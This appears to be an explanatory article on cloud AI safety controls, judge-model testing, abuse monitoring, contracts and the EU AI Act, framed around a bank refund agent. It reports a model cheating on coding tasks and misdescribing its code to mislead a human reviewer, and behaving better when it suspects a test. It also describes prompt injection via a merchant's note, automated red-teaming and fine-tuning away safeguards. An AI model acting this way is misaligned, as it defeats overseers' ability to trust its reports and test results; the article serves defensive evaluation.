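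Bellamkonda asks what Greenlight does when an agent tries something that no rule covers. By default, Greenlight blocks any tool or network destination that the team has not approved. New uses of an approved tool are harder to handle. For example, a bank that let its agent send email to confirm refunds might find it using email to negotiate with merchants. The gateway might not block those emails unless the rules limited the recipients or the purpose.

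None of this protects the bank if a call bypasses the gateway. A developer might have given the agent a direct connection to the payments system during testing and forgotten to remove it. AWS's main defence is to block network destinations by default, so that a sandboxed agent has no other route. But Greenlight's permission analysis covers only the gateway and the running agent that the customer names. As Dickson notes, AWS warns in its documentation that the analysis does not rule out the agent reaching another gateway. The bank can reduce this risk by storing the payments password only in the gateway, so that the agent can't sign in through a forgotten connection.

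## Automated safety tests sold with the platform

Automated tests can find a forgotten connection to the payments system before an attacker does. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a similar gap in a demonstration agent for bank support. The agent had a working authorisation check for deposit accounts, but services added later for loans, brokerage and client records never called it. Reviewing the check's code would not have revealed the problem, because the code was correct. Automated tests found it by sending the agent requests for each kind of record.

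Most of the automated tests that AWS, Microsoft and Google sell rely on a judge model, which grades another model's output against written criteria.

| Service | What it takes in | What it runs | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's built-in safety evaluators | Questions and answers, plus tool calls for some agent checks | Microsoft's own grading models | Pass or fail with a reason, and the share of failures |
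| Microsoft's Safety Rubric Evaluators (preview) | The customer's written policy and the agent's responses | Microsoft's own grading models | Two separate failure rates, for forbidden behaviour and for wrongly refused requests |
| Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent | A model or application, and a choice of risks | Simulated attacks, then the safety evaluators | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| AWS's AgentCore Evaluations | Records of an agent's sessions | Ready-made or custom judge models | Scores with explanations |
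| Google's Gen AI evals | Prompts and answers | A model that writes pass/fail criteria for each prompt, or fixed criteria | Share of criteria passed |

Microsoft's built-in evaluators for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm grade severity from 0 to 7. By default, an answer passes if it scores 3 or lower, so raising this threshold makes the test more lenient. Microsoft also offers checks for data leaks and prohibited actions by agents, both in preview in mid-2026. None of the built-in evaluators covers money laundering or improper refunds, so the bank would have to write its own criteria for those.

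### From a written rule to a grade

Safety Rubric Evaluators build on ASSERT, an open-source framework that Microsoft released in June 2026. Suppose the bank's rule is that the agent may refund a duplicate charge after confirming both payments, and must never refund a payment to anyone but the person who made it. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes a process that would run like this:

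1. A language model expands the rule into a list of allowed and forbidden behaviours. One forbidden behaviour might be paying before looking up the transaction. The bank's policy staff correct the list.
2. The software writes test cases for the conditions that the team chooses, such as the type of request, the kind of customer and the available tools. Some cases are ordinary requests and others are hostile.
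3. The agent works through the cases while the software records its tool calls, the documents it retrieves and its final replies.
4. A judge model grades each record. It gives a verdict, a reason, the rule it applied and the action that decided the matter.
5. The team compares the failure rates with the limits it has set for a release.

The record in the third step matters because two agents can send the same confirmation even if only one of them checked the payment before making it.

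Combining grades into one score can hide a serious failure on one criterion if the other grades are high. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)* describes a version in which the judge grades each criterion from 1 to 5. The service takes the weighted average of the grades and divides it by 5, and the default pass mark is 0.5. In Microsoft's example, a restaurant agent books a table for 12 despite a limit of 8, and it fails with a score of 0.35 because the judge gives it low grades throughout.

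The agent could easily have passed. With Microsoft's weights, it would have scored 0.59 if the judge had given it the lowest grade for policy, tool use and general quality, but full marks for understanding the request, collecting the details and writing clearly. If policy had been its only low grade, it would have scored 0.87.

In November 2026, Microsoft added a checklist option that requires a response to pass every applicable check (Microsoft, 2026). A bank should use this option for any rule that a response must not break, however polite it is.

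### An automated attack run

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent runs its attacks with PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from the company's red team. Microsoft extended the product, then in preview, to test agents as well as models (Microsoft, 2025).

The customer chooses a target and the risks to test. Each attack has a goal, such as getting the assistant to reveal another customer's balance. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* offered up to 100 prepared goals per risk category, and customers could add their own. The software sends the attacks as a hostile user would, and the safety evaluators grade each answer. The customer then gets a scorecard with the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that succeeded.

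Suppose 12 of 400 attacks on the refund agent succeed, a rate of 3%. If there were 100 attacks in each of four categories and all 12 successes were data leaks, the success rate in that category would be 12%. A real attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 26%.

The attack success rate also depends on everything between the attacker and the model. Microsoft published results for one application running on three small, older models. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 2% with Llama 3.1 8B and 12.5% with Hermes 3 3B. But GPT-4o mini ran on Azure, whose content filter caught many of the attacks, while the other two ran without that filter. The 0% rate therefore measures the model and filter together, which is what a team needs to know before launching the application, but the results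 don't compare the models fairly.

### What a clean result allows

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If an agent fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

If an agent passes all 300 tests, its true failure rate could still reasonably be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent with that failure rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. If the bank handled a million refunds a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 bad ones. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 tests without a failure.

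Small scans therefore prove little. Microsoft's *Task 01*, a workshop exercise, runs 20 attacks, five in each of four categories. If all 20 failed, the true success rate of such attacks could still be about 14%. For a single category, it could be as high as 45%. These figures also hold only if the tests resemble real use and differ from one another, so 300 rewordings of one complaint provide much less evidence than 300 distinct tests.

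### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When a test does report failures, some of them will be the judge's errors. Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations and correctly clears 97% of good answers, and it reports violations in 6% of cases. The true rate is

true rate = (reported rate + share of good answers cleared − 1) / (share of violations caught + share of good answers cleared − 1)

or (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), which is about 3.4%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

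Out of 10,000 answers, about 345 would be real violations. The judge would correctly flag 310 of them and wrongly flag 290 good answers, so nearly half of its 600 flags would be false.

The correction is very sensitive to how often the judge clears good answers:

| Share of good answers cleared | True violation rate if the judge reports 6% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2% |
| 97% | 3.4% |
| 99% | 5.6% |

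To measure that share, people have to label some answers. If the judge cleared 194 of 200 answers that people considered good, the measured share would be 97%, but the true share could be between about 94% and 99%. The violation rate could then be between roughly zero and 5.6%. A team with a sample this small would do better to read the flagged answers than to rely on the formula.

The 35 violations that the judge missed are scattered among 9,400 cleared answers, so reading only the flagged answers won't reveal them. A reviewer who read 50 of the cleared answers at random would find none of the 35 about 83% of the time. Microsoft's *Turn Human Feedback into a Reusable Quality Bar for AI Agents* (2026) introduces a preview feature for feeding reviewers' findings back into the tests, and gives the example of a team that reviewed 50 conversations out of 10,000. Fifty conversations may be enough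 to improve the criteria, but they are far too few to measure a rare failure.

### How well judges agree with people

In Microsoft's own validation of ASSERT, which covered more than ten kinds of behaviour, judge models typically agreed with human reviewers on 80–90% of cases. This was nearly as often as the reviewers agreed with each other (about 90%). GPT-5.4 did about as well as the judge models when Faulkner and colleagues had it check filters' decisions against labelled data.

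Agreement is a poor guide to safety when violations are rare. If 5 answers in 100 break a rule, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time. Microsoft's range doesn't separate missed violations from false alarms, but the correction formula needs a rate for each. Microsoft found that judge models differ in strictness and can be unreliable where a policy draws fine distinctions. A team that switches judges should therefore regrade some old cases with the new judge before comparing new scores with old ones.

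When a judge and a person disagree, the person may sometimes be the one who is wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes checking cases in which a grader had accused Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating on coding tasks. The accusations first looked like grader errors, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own code and that its explanation had misled the human reader.

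### Testing before and after release

A team can run these tests automatically whenever it changes an agent's instructions, tools or model, and block the release if the results are worse than before. The comparison requires using the same test cases each time, since otherwise a better score might just mean easier questions.

Microsoft used frozen sets to compare fixes for its bank-support agent. On 72 prompts about the missing authorisation check, the original agent broke the rule 8% of the time. Stronger instructions reduced this to 6%, and a fixed rule outside the model to zero. If those percentages cover all 72 prompts, they correspond to about six, four and zero violations. The difference between six and four could easily be chance. Zero violations in 72 prompts is also compatible with a true rate of about 4%, so the better reason to trust the fixed rule is that it applies the same condition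 to every kind of record.

The second problem was pressure from people who claimed authority they had not proved. Microsoft tested two fixes, stronger instructions and a separate classifier, on 120 new cases. Both eliminated the forbidden behaviour in these cases, but the stronger instructions made the agent mishandle 47% of legitimate requests, compared with 27% for both the original agent and the one with the classifier. The classifier was clearly better, but a team that measured only forbidden behaviour would have rated the two fixes as equal. Even with the classifier, a real bank could hardly launch an agent that mishandled more than a quarter of legitimate requests. All the cases were synthetic, and Microsoft does not present the rates as estimates for live systems.

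If the bank blocked any version that failed even one of 300 varied tests, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would be blocked about 26% of the time. A team with a deadline would be tempted to rerun the tests until the agent passed. The bank could require a person to examine each failure and forbid reruns until the team changes the agent.

After release, the platform can grade a sample of live conversations. Microsoft says a score means the same thing in testing and production because the evaluators are identical. The grading criteria are the same, but the failure rates aren't directly comparable, because a test set may be half attacks while live traffic contains very few. Live grading also happens after the agent has acted, so it can reveal that the agent has been issuing incorrect refunds for days but can't recover the money.

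### Why providers build the tests in

Providers argue that teams are more likely to run a test if it is already in the platform. Otherwise, a team that wants to attack its own application has to find a toolkit, write the attacks, connect a judge and build a report. A 2025 conference talk, summarised by AI Engineer, presented Microsoft's product as a way to give ordinary developers specialist tools without that work. Microsoft also added a wizard that lets staff start a scan without writing code.

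The argument is plausible, especially for a company with hundreds of applications. The bank might hire outside specialists to test its refund agent, but probably not to test an assistant that answers questions about the staff canteen. A modest automated test that runs after every change could find problems in the canteen assistant that nobody would otherwise look for.

### When the seller of the control also sells the test

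A company that sells both a filter and its test has an interest in good results, and it can also unintentionally make the same mistake in both. Microsoft's evaluator for copyrighted text, for example, uses a classifier from Azure AI Content Safety, a service that Azure's filters also use. If a guardrail uses the same classifier, the test will miss any passage that the guardrail misses. Microsoft's harm evaluators also cover the same four categories as Azure's harm filters, which caught none of the harmful finance messages in the test by Kang and colleagues.

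Microsoft also ranks the safest models in its catalogue, as Liu (2025) announced in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*. A ranking like this helps customers choose, but Microsoft earns money from the models and decides what the ranking measures.

Microsoft advertises the evaluators and the red-teaming agent as a way to "prove" that controls hold, but its engineers warn that an ASSERT evaluation is not a compliance certification or a substitute for human review. The engineers are right, since even 300 clean tests are consistent with a 1% failure rate. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft's policy paper on the most advanced models, argues that credible testing combines internal evaluation with independent assessment, and with government testing for the most serious risks, and that outside scrutiny should increase with risk. By that standard,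 a customer could rely on the built-in tests for the canteen assistant, but should also have the refund agent tested by someone who doesn't sell its guardrails.

ASSERT and PyRIT are open source, so outsiders can inspect them and customers can run them with another company's judge. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested PyRIT on agents and found it strong at running attacks over several turns and recording the results. It was weaker at tracking an agent's state and analysing behaviour over long tasks, which is where the refund agent might go wrong.

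### Tests that age and models that notice them

Frozen test sets become less useful as teams reuse them. Each time a team fixes a failure, the agent fits those cases better, so a perfect score on 72 familiar prompts is weak evidence of how it will handle the next customer. A bank can keep one frozen set for comparing versions and, before each major release, write a new set that the application team never sees.

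New cases won't help if the model recognises them as tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave normally, so what matters is whether the suspicion changes its behaviour. peralice tried to measure this by giving Fable 5.2 a coding task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls these results tentative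 because they come from a few days' work.

Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 supports the same conclusion. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found signs that the model's awareness of a test had affected a real choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reported almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

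If the bank's agent reacted as strongly as Fable 5.2 did, a 1% failure rate in testing could mean about 5% with real customers. Neither the 3/*n* rule nor the correction for the judge's errors would reveal the difference, because both are valid only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. Test cases built from real complaints, with the personal details changed, would be harder to recognise as tests than invented attacks. Grading live traffic avoids much of the problem. A fixed refund limit at the gateway applies whether or not the model treats a request as a test.

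## Controls that the customer cannot switch off alone

The bank can set its own refund limit, but its cloud providers keep control of some other settings. For example, the fraud desk cannot turn off Azure's violence filter on its own.

### Permission to turn off a filter

Any Azure customer can change the thresholds of the harm filters, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or have it annotate text without blocking it. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, only "managed customers" could apply in December 2025, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. In mid-2026, approval was still required, but customers could apply if they had a Microsoft account team or were in certain programmes.

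Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a Scottish start-up that handles sensitive material. The company had already set its filters to block only high-severity content, but one of them still blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless. The start-up applied to have its filters modified, and Microsoft turned it down, giving the reason as "Unmanaged". This is a single case, but it shows that a company's commercial relationship with Microsoft can matter more than its reason for asking. A small firm may not have the account team that a large bank probably has, even if both investigate the same scam letters.

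The approval rule also does little about the refund agent's main risk. In December 2025, any customer could turn off Microsoft's detector for prompt attacks without approval.

### Abuse monitoring

A customer who has permission to turn off a filter is still subject to the provider's own screening. Microsoft has a separate application form for customers who want an exemption from that screening. If a bank's fraud desk sends a model hundreds of scam letters a day, an automated classifier could easily mistake the bank for a scammer revising drafts.

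An authorised Microsoft employee may then read the flagged prompts and answers on a secure workstation, with a manager's approval. If the bank's Azure OpenAI resources are in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are too. If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the bank, which usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends its access. Microsoft skips the human review for customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring.

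AWS also starts with automated detection. It then emails the address on the customer's account to ask for an explanation, and if nobody replies, it may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If that address belonged to an employee who had left, the bank could miss the email and lose all three applications.

If Google's classifiers detect suspicious activity, Google may log the prompts for up to 90 days. Its employees can read them and contact the customer. A customer can lose access to all of Google Cloud, not just the models, for serious or repeated abuse. Google Cloud exempts customers with a Master Agreement from this logging by default, and others can request an exemption. The bank's encryption keys would not protect the logs, because Google does not use customers' own keys to encrypt them.

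On a single cloud, the amount of text that the provider stores can depend on the model:

| Model and cloud | What the provider stores | For how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | – | Nobody |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Traffic that a classifier flags | Up to 30 days | Nobody; software analyses it |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS staff, if a classifier flags it |
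| Gemini on Google Cloud, standard terms | Prompts linked to suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Google staff |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged |

AWS may also store, review and report images that appear to show child sexual abuse.

These terms change often. In September 2025, Google Cloud kept standard logs for only 30 days. For its most closely monitored models, it kept logs for up to 60 days in May 2026 and up to 30 days by the end of July. In April 2026, AWS still stored no prompts or answers for abuse detection, although it could share anonymised classifier results with model developers.

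### What zero data retention changes

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store the customer's prompts and outputs. On Bedrock, the customer chooses how much retention to allow. AWS's *Data retention* lists the main settings from least to most permissive, starting with "none", then "default", and ending with "aws_review", which lets AWS staff read stored text. A model works only if the customer's setting is at least as permissive as the model requires.

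Suppose headquarters sets the refund team's account to "none", and the team then tries Claude Fable 5.1, which requires human review. AWS returns an error and stores nothing. But the team could override the account's setting by setting its own project to "aws_review", and so agree, on its own, to let AWS staff read customers' complaints. Headquarters can prevent this with an organisation policy that forbids the setting, and AWS supplies a sample policy.

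The setting grants permission but does not by itself make AWS store anything. If the same project also used Claude Opus 4.8, AWS would still keep none of that model's traffic.

Google has a similar weak point. Before a project can use Claude Fable, someone must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which overrides the customer's earlier choices about storage and review. That person confirms that they have authority to bind the company, but Google's software checks only for a permission that comes with a common administrator role. The bank's central administrator should therefore restrict that permission.

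Zero data retention does not turn off safeguards that act immediately. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with this arrangement, and that Anthropic may withdraw it. Customers can also lose features that depend on stored data. For OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS normally stores responses for 30 days so that an application can retrieve them later. An application can request that responses not be stored, but OpenAI warns that this does not guarantee zero retention, because AWS may still keep flagged traffic. Only the "none" setting guarantees it, and AWS must approve that setting for models that normally require storage.

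### A developer's rules on another company's cloud

A bank that uses Claude through AWS also accepts rules from Anthropic. Anthropic calls its most capable models Covered Models and requires 30 days of data retention for them on every cloud. Covered Models include Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable, which is the same underlying model with additional safeguards.

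When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. With every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed within AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By October, AWS no longer shared this content with Anthropic. It now stores the data itself, and its own staff do the review that Anthropic requires.

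The position on Google Cloud is less clear. Google's documentation from August 2026 says customers must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic examines the data there, but a bank should ask for a written answer about who can read it.

AWS customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic runs that service under its own terms and handles the stored data, so two departments that both use "Claude on AWS" may have their customers' complaints held by different companies.

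Anthropic's classifiers also work on other companies' clouds. In June 2026, Classmethod's *I tried out Claude Fable 5* tested the model on Amazon Bedrock. The safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Anthropic had said that a blocked request would go to the older Opus 4.8, but on Bedrock the application received an empty answer labeled "content_filtered". Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate would probably be higher at a fraud desk that examines malicious attachments, so its software needs to handle empty answers.

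AWS runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock, and it stores and automatically analyses the traffic that classifiers flag. Under the "default" or "none" setting, AWS does not share the content with OpenAI, so OpenAI depends on AWS to notice misuse of its models there.

Model developers' usage policies, which limit by contract what customers may do, also apply on Bedrock. AWS warns public-sector customers that these policies may restrict surveillance, facial recognition and automated decision-making. The developer can grant exceptions to some limits but not others. If the bank wants its refund agent to recognise customers' faces, it should read the model developer's policy before building anything.

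### The privacy objection and the reply

Security analysts at Securosis objected to the original Fable terms because data would no longer stay within AWS, which had been a main reason for using Bedrock. Without that protection, they argued, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

Regulated companies had practical objections too. Some told Anthropic that if another company held their data, they would have to notify all their customers and revise contracts. Others handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports that only certain people may read. A promise not to train on the data was not enough for these companies.

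Anthropic replies that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In one method, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works. A system that deleted each request immediately could not connect them. Anthropic also says that its staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

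Better automated monitoring can reduce how much people need to read. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after answering, reporting whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm and how urgently a person should look. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations flagged by a stronger classifier, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't measure the misuse that both missed. Since most conversations are harmless, even a 1% rate would produce many false alarms, and reviewers would need the urgency scores to decide what to read first.

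In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and it entered public beta in November, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it works:

1. The customer stores the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
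2. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials.
3. The systems send any flags to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate, with no need for review by Anthropic's employees.

This answers much of the privacy objection while still allowing requests to be compared over time. It also suggests that monitoring never depended on Anthropic's staff reading customers' text. Eligible Bedrock customers have zero data retention for Fable until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days, and it plans to let them use their own storage and keys for it.

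The weakness is that the customer investigates itself. A bank would have every reason to act on the flag if a criminal stole an employee's credentials, but a company deliberately using Claude to attack its competitors would have no such incentive. Real-time classifiers might stop some of that company's requests, but the monitoring would send the evidence to the company itself.

### When the model runs in the customer's building

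On 2 December 2026, AWS began offering Claude on customers' own premises through its AI Factories product. The bank could then process every prompt and answer in its own data centre, as Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) explains. The bank would supply only the space and power, while AWS would install and operate the equipment. Applications would reach Claude through the same Bedrock interfaces as before. OpenAI's models are also becoming available this way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

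This changes where the data is more than it changes who controls the model. KIberblick's *Claude on-premises* (2026), a German analysis, notes that AWS and Anthropic still decide which models are available, and that access to Fable depends on the country. Neither company describes a version that works without an outside connection, or suggests that customers own the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or can take them elsewhere. The bank therefore could not simply retrain Claude to ignore Anthropic's rules.

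The privacy gain could still be large. Amazon says that its hardware prevents AWS operators from seeing the customer's data and that Anthropic has no access to it either. KIberblick found no independent test of that protection and raises the open legal question of whether US authorities could use the CLOUD Act, a law on data that American companies control, to demand data that AWS says it cannot reach. A bank that wanted to run Fable on its premises should ask where AWS would store the 30 days of traffic and who would review it.

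### Controls that depend on cooperation

All these controls work best when the company running the model wants them to work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines this problem by classifying 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use. Six monitor activity, seven verify reports about that activity, and seven enforce limits. Fifteen of the 20, including all seven enforcement methods, have a technical basis in commercial products.

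Ansari rated each mechanism against three levels of attacker skill and four roles: the developer, the deployer that runs the model or builds it into a product, the end user, and the person who fine-tunes or extends it. Some of these 12 combinations do not apply to every mechanism.

| Mechanism | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control for each customer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
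| Output filtering | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Rules on agents' actions | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Limits on tools, including sandboxes | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to shut down a deployment | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A mechanism's commercial availability is therefore weak evidence of its strength. The readiness ratings hold only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. No mechanism was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. These are expert judgements, not test results. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two slightly more cautiously.

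Secure hardware can produce evidence of which model and code handled a request, which could help a bank check a provider's privacy claims. This is one of the less developed mechanisms. In documentation from May 2026, Ansari found that the technology existed but that neither AWS nor Google offered this evidence through its model service.

#### Open-weight models

The balance of control changes most with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company can fine-tune such a model (train it further on its own examples) until it no longer refuses certain requests. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, but controls outside it can survive if the model stays on a provider's platform. For example, AWS still screens customised versions of its Nova models for abuse when customers run them on its SageMaker service, according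 to *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

Providers don't monitor every model on their platforms equally. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the storage rule that applies to OpenAI's closed models. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, Azure's terms for image models from Black Forest Labs make the customer responsible for filtering or reviewing outputs and for monitoring end users.

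If the bank moved an open-weight model to its own servers, no cloud provider would screen the traffic. The model's developer might still forbid misuse in the licence, but would have no direct way to detect it. The fraud desk could fine-tune the model to summarise threats and scam letters without asking Microsoft for permission, but a scammer could also fine-tune the same model to write them.

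## Who is responsible when the controls fail

Suppose an instruction hidden in a merchant's note gets past every check, and the bank's refund agent pays £1,900 to a fraudster. The bank rented the model, the filters and the gateway, but under the cloud providers' standard terms it would probably bear the loss.

### What the contracts leave with the customer

Google Cloud makes the customer "solely responsible" for an AI agent's actions, access and supervision. The customer is also solely responsible for using, changing or not using safety filters, even if Google made the change at the customer's request. Google warns that its generative AI services may produce inaccurate or offensive output and are not designed to meet a customer's legal or regulatory obligations.

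In its service terms of May 2026, AWS makes customers responsible for the lawful use of its AI services, including models from other developers. The terms are stricter for AgentCore Payments, a preview service that lets agents pay outside sellers. Customers must test and monitor their use of the service, add suitable safeguards such as human approval, and accept sole responsibility for disputed transactions.

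Customers also have safety obligations to the provider. AWS forbids them from intentionally circumventing safety filters. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* has required strong technical limits on inputs and outputs, thorough testing and extra safeguards suited to the application. Under these terms, a filter is a tool that the customer operates, so the customer is responsible for what it misses unless the two sides have negotiated terms more favorable to the customer.

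A customer can also break the terms by accident. Google does not allow its generative AI services in applications that people under 18 are likely to use, and it may suspend a customer on suspicion alone. A bank that offers children's accounts should check this rule before putting a Gemini assistant on its public website.

Customers get the weakest terms for previews, which include some of the newest controls, such as AWS Greenlight and AWS's stateful guardrails. AWS provides previews "as is" and limits its liability to what the customer paid for the preview in the previous 12 months, which is nothing if the preview was free. Google limits its liability to $25,000 or the contract's ordinary limit, whichever is lower. AWS advises against using previews for sensitive data, and Google advises against using them for personal data, unless they state otherwise for a particular preview. Customers'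 complaints often contain both kinds of data, so the bank should be wary of relying on a preview to protect its refund agent.

### A reward for keeping filters on

The providers do accept one large risk. All three offer an indemnity, a promise to defend the customer against claims that a model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement. Microsoft's version, the Customer Copyright Commitment, applies only if the customer has used the guardrails and content filters built into Microsoft's products (Microsoft, 2024). AWS and Google set similar conditions.

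| Provider | Models covered | Controls the customer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI's models on Azure, among other products | Specific filters for each use, an instruction to the model, and testing |
| AWS | Amazon's own models, such as Nova and Titan | Any "available filters and other tools" |
| Google | Google's own models, such as Gemini | Filters, source citations and other tools for responsible use |

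Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets the most detailed conditions. For open-ended writing tasks, the filter for copyrighted text and the detector for direct prompt attacks must block what they find. The application must instruct the model not to infringe copyright. The customer must also test for copied material, fix any serious problem, and keep a report to give Microsoft if there is a claim.

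These conditions affect technical choices. A customer can switch off the prompt-attack detector without Microsoft's approval, but may lose its copyright cover. The cover also excludes text that Microsoft's filter flags only after the application has started showing it to the user. This gives teams a reason to hold back a streamed reply until the filter has checked it.

Microsoft's list does not include the violence filter, so the fraud desk could turn that filter off, with approval, and keep its copyright cover. AWS's wording is broader and, read literally, could deny cover to a fraud desk that used an Amazon model without the violence filter, even though that filter does nothing to prevent copyright infringement. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but the bank should ask AWS for a written answer. Google's wording is similarly broad for claims about output, but its cover for claims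 about training data has no filter condition.

The AWS and Google indemnities do not cover Claude. Anthropic itself sells its models on Bedrock, under its own terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Google excludes models that come with separate terms. A bank that switched from Gemini to Claude would therefore need to check what Anthropic promises.

The bank could not recover the £1,900 under any of the indemnities, because they do not cover wrong payments, false statements about fees or leaked personal data. Microsoft's list also does not require the detector for indirect attacks, which might have caught the merchant's note. The contracts give the bank a financial reason to run the copyright filter, but no similar reason to run the checks that matter most for refunds.

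### Who has which duties under the EU AI Act

A contract can decide who pays, but it can't remove duties that the law places on the bank. The EU AI Act assigns duties by role, and "provider" in the Act does not mean cloud provider:

- **The provider of a general-purpose model** develops a model that others can use for many purposes. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.
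- **The provider of an AI system** develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.
- **The deployer** uses an AI system in its work.

Anthropic is the model provider for Claude. If the bank builds its refund agent on Claude for its own use, it is probably both the system's provider and its deployer. If it buys a finished agent from a software company, it is normally only the deployer.

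The Act has no separate role for a cloud provider. Google is the model provider for Gemini, but AWS's role is less clear when it hosts Claude. AWS did not develop the model or the bank's application, so it may count mainly as a supplier of services to the bank.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which must have risk management, logging and human oversight. The bank's three applications probably fall outside this class, although the public assistant must make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. A model that assessed people's creditworthiness for mortgages would be high-risk, but the Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from that category.

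#### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the main dates now in force:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
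| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce certain sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The rules for credit assessment are among those postponed to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice only once countries have set up those authorities.

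A mortgage system that the bank launches before December 2027 will generally be exempt from the high-risk duties until the bank significantly changes its design. This could encourage companies to launch early and then avoid redesigns, even ones that would make their systems safer.

The new regulation also affects companies that sell safety controls. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Either side can now be fined for failing to make this agreement. If the bank rented a guardrail for its mortgage system, this duty would probably cover the guardrail's seller. Google's general disclaimer about regulatory obligations would not satisfy it.

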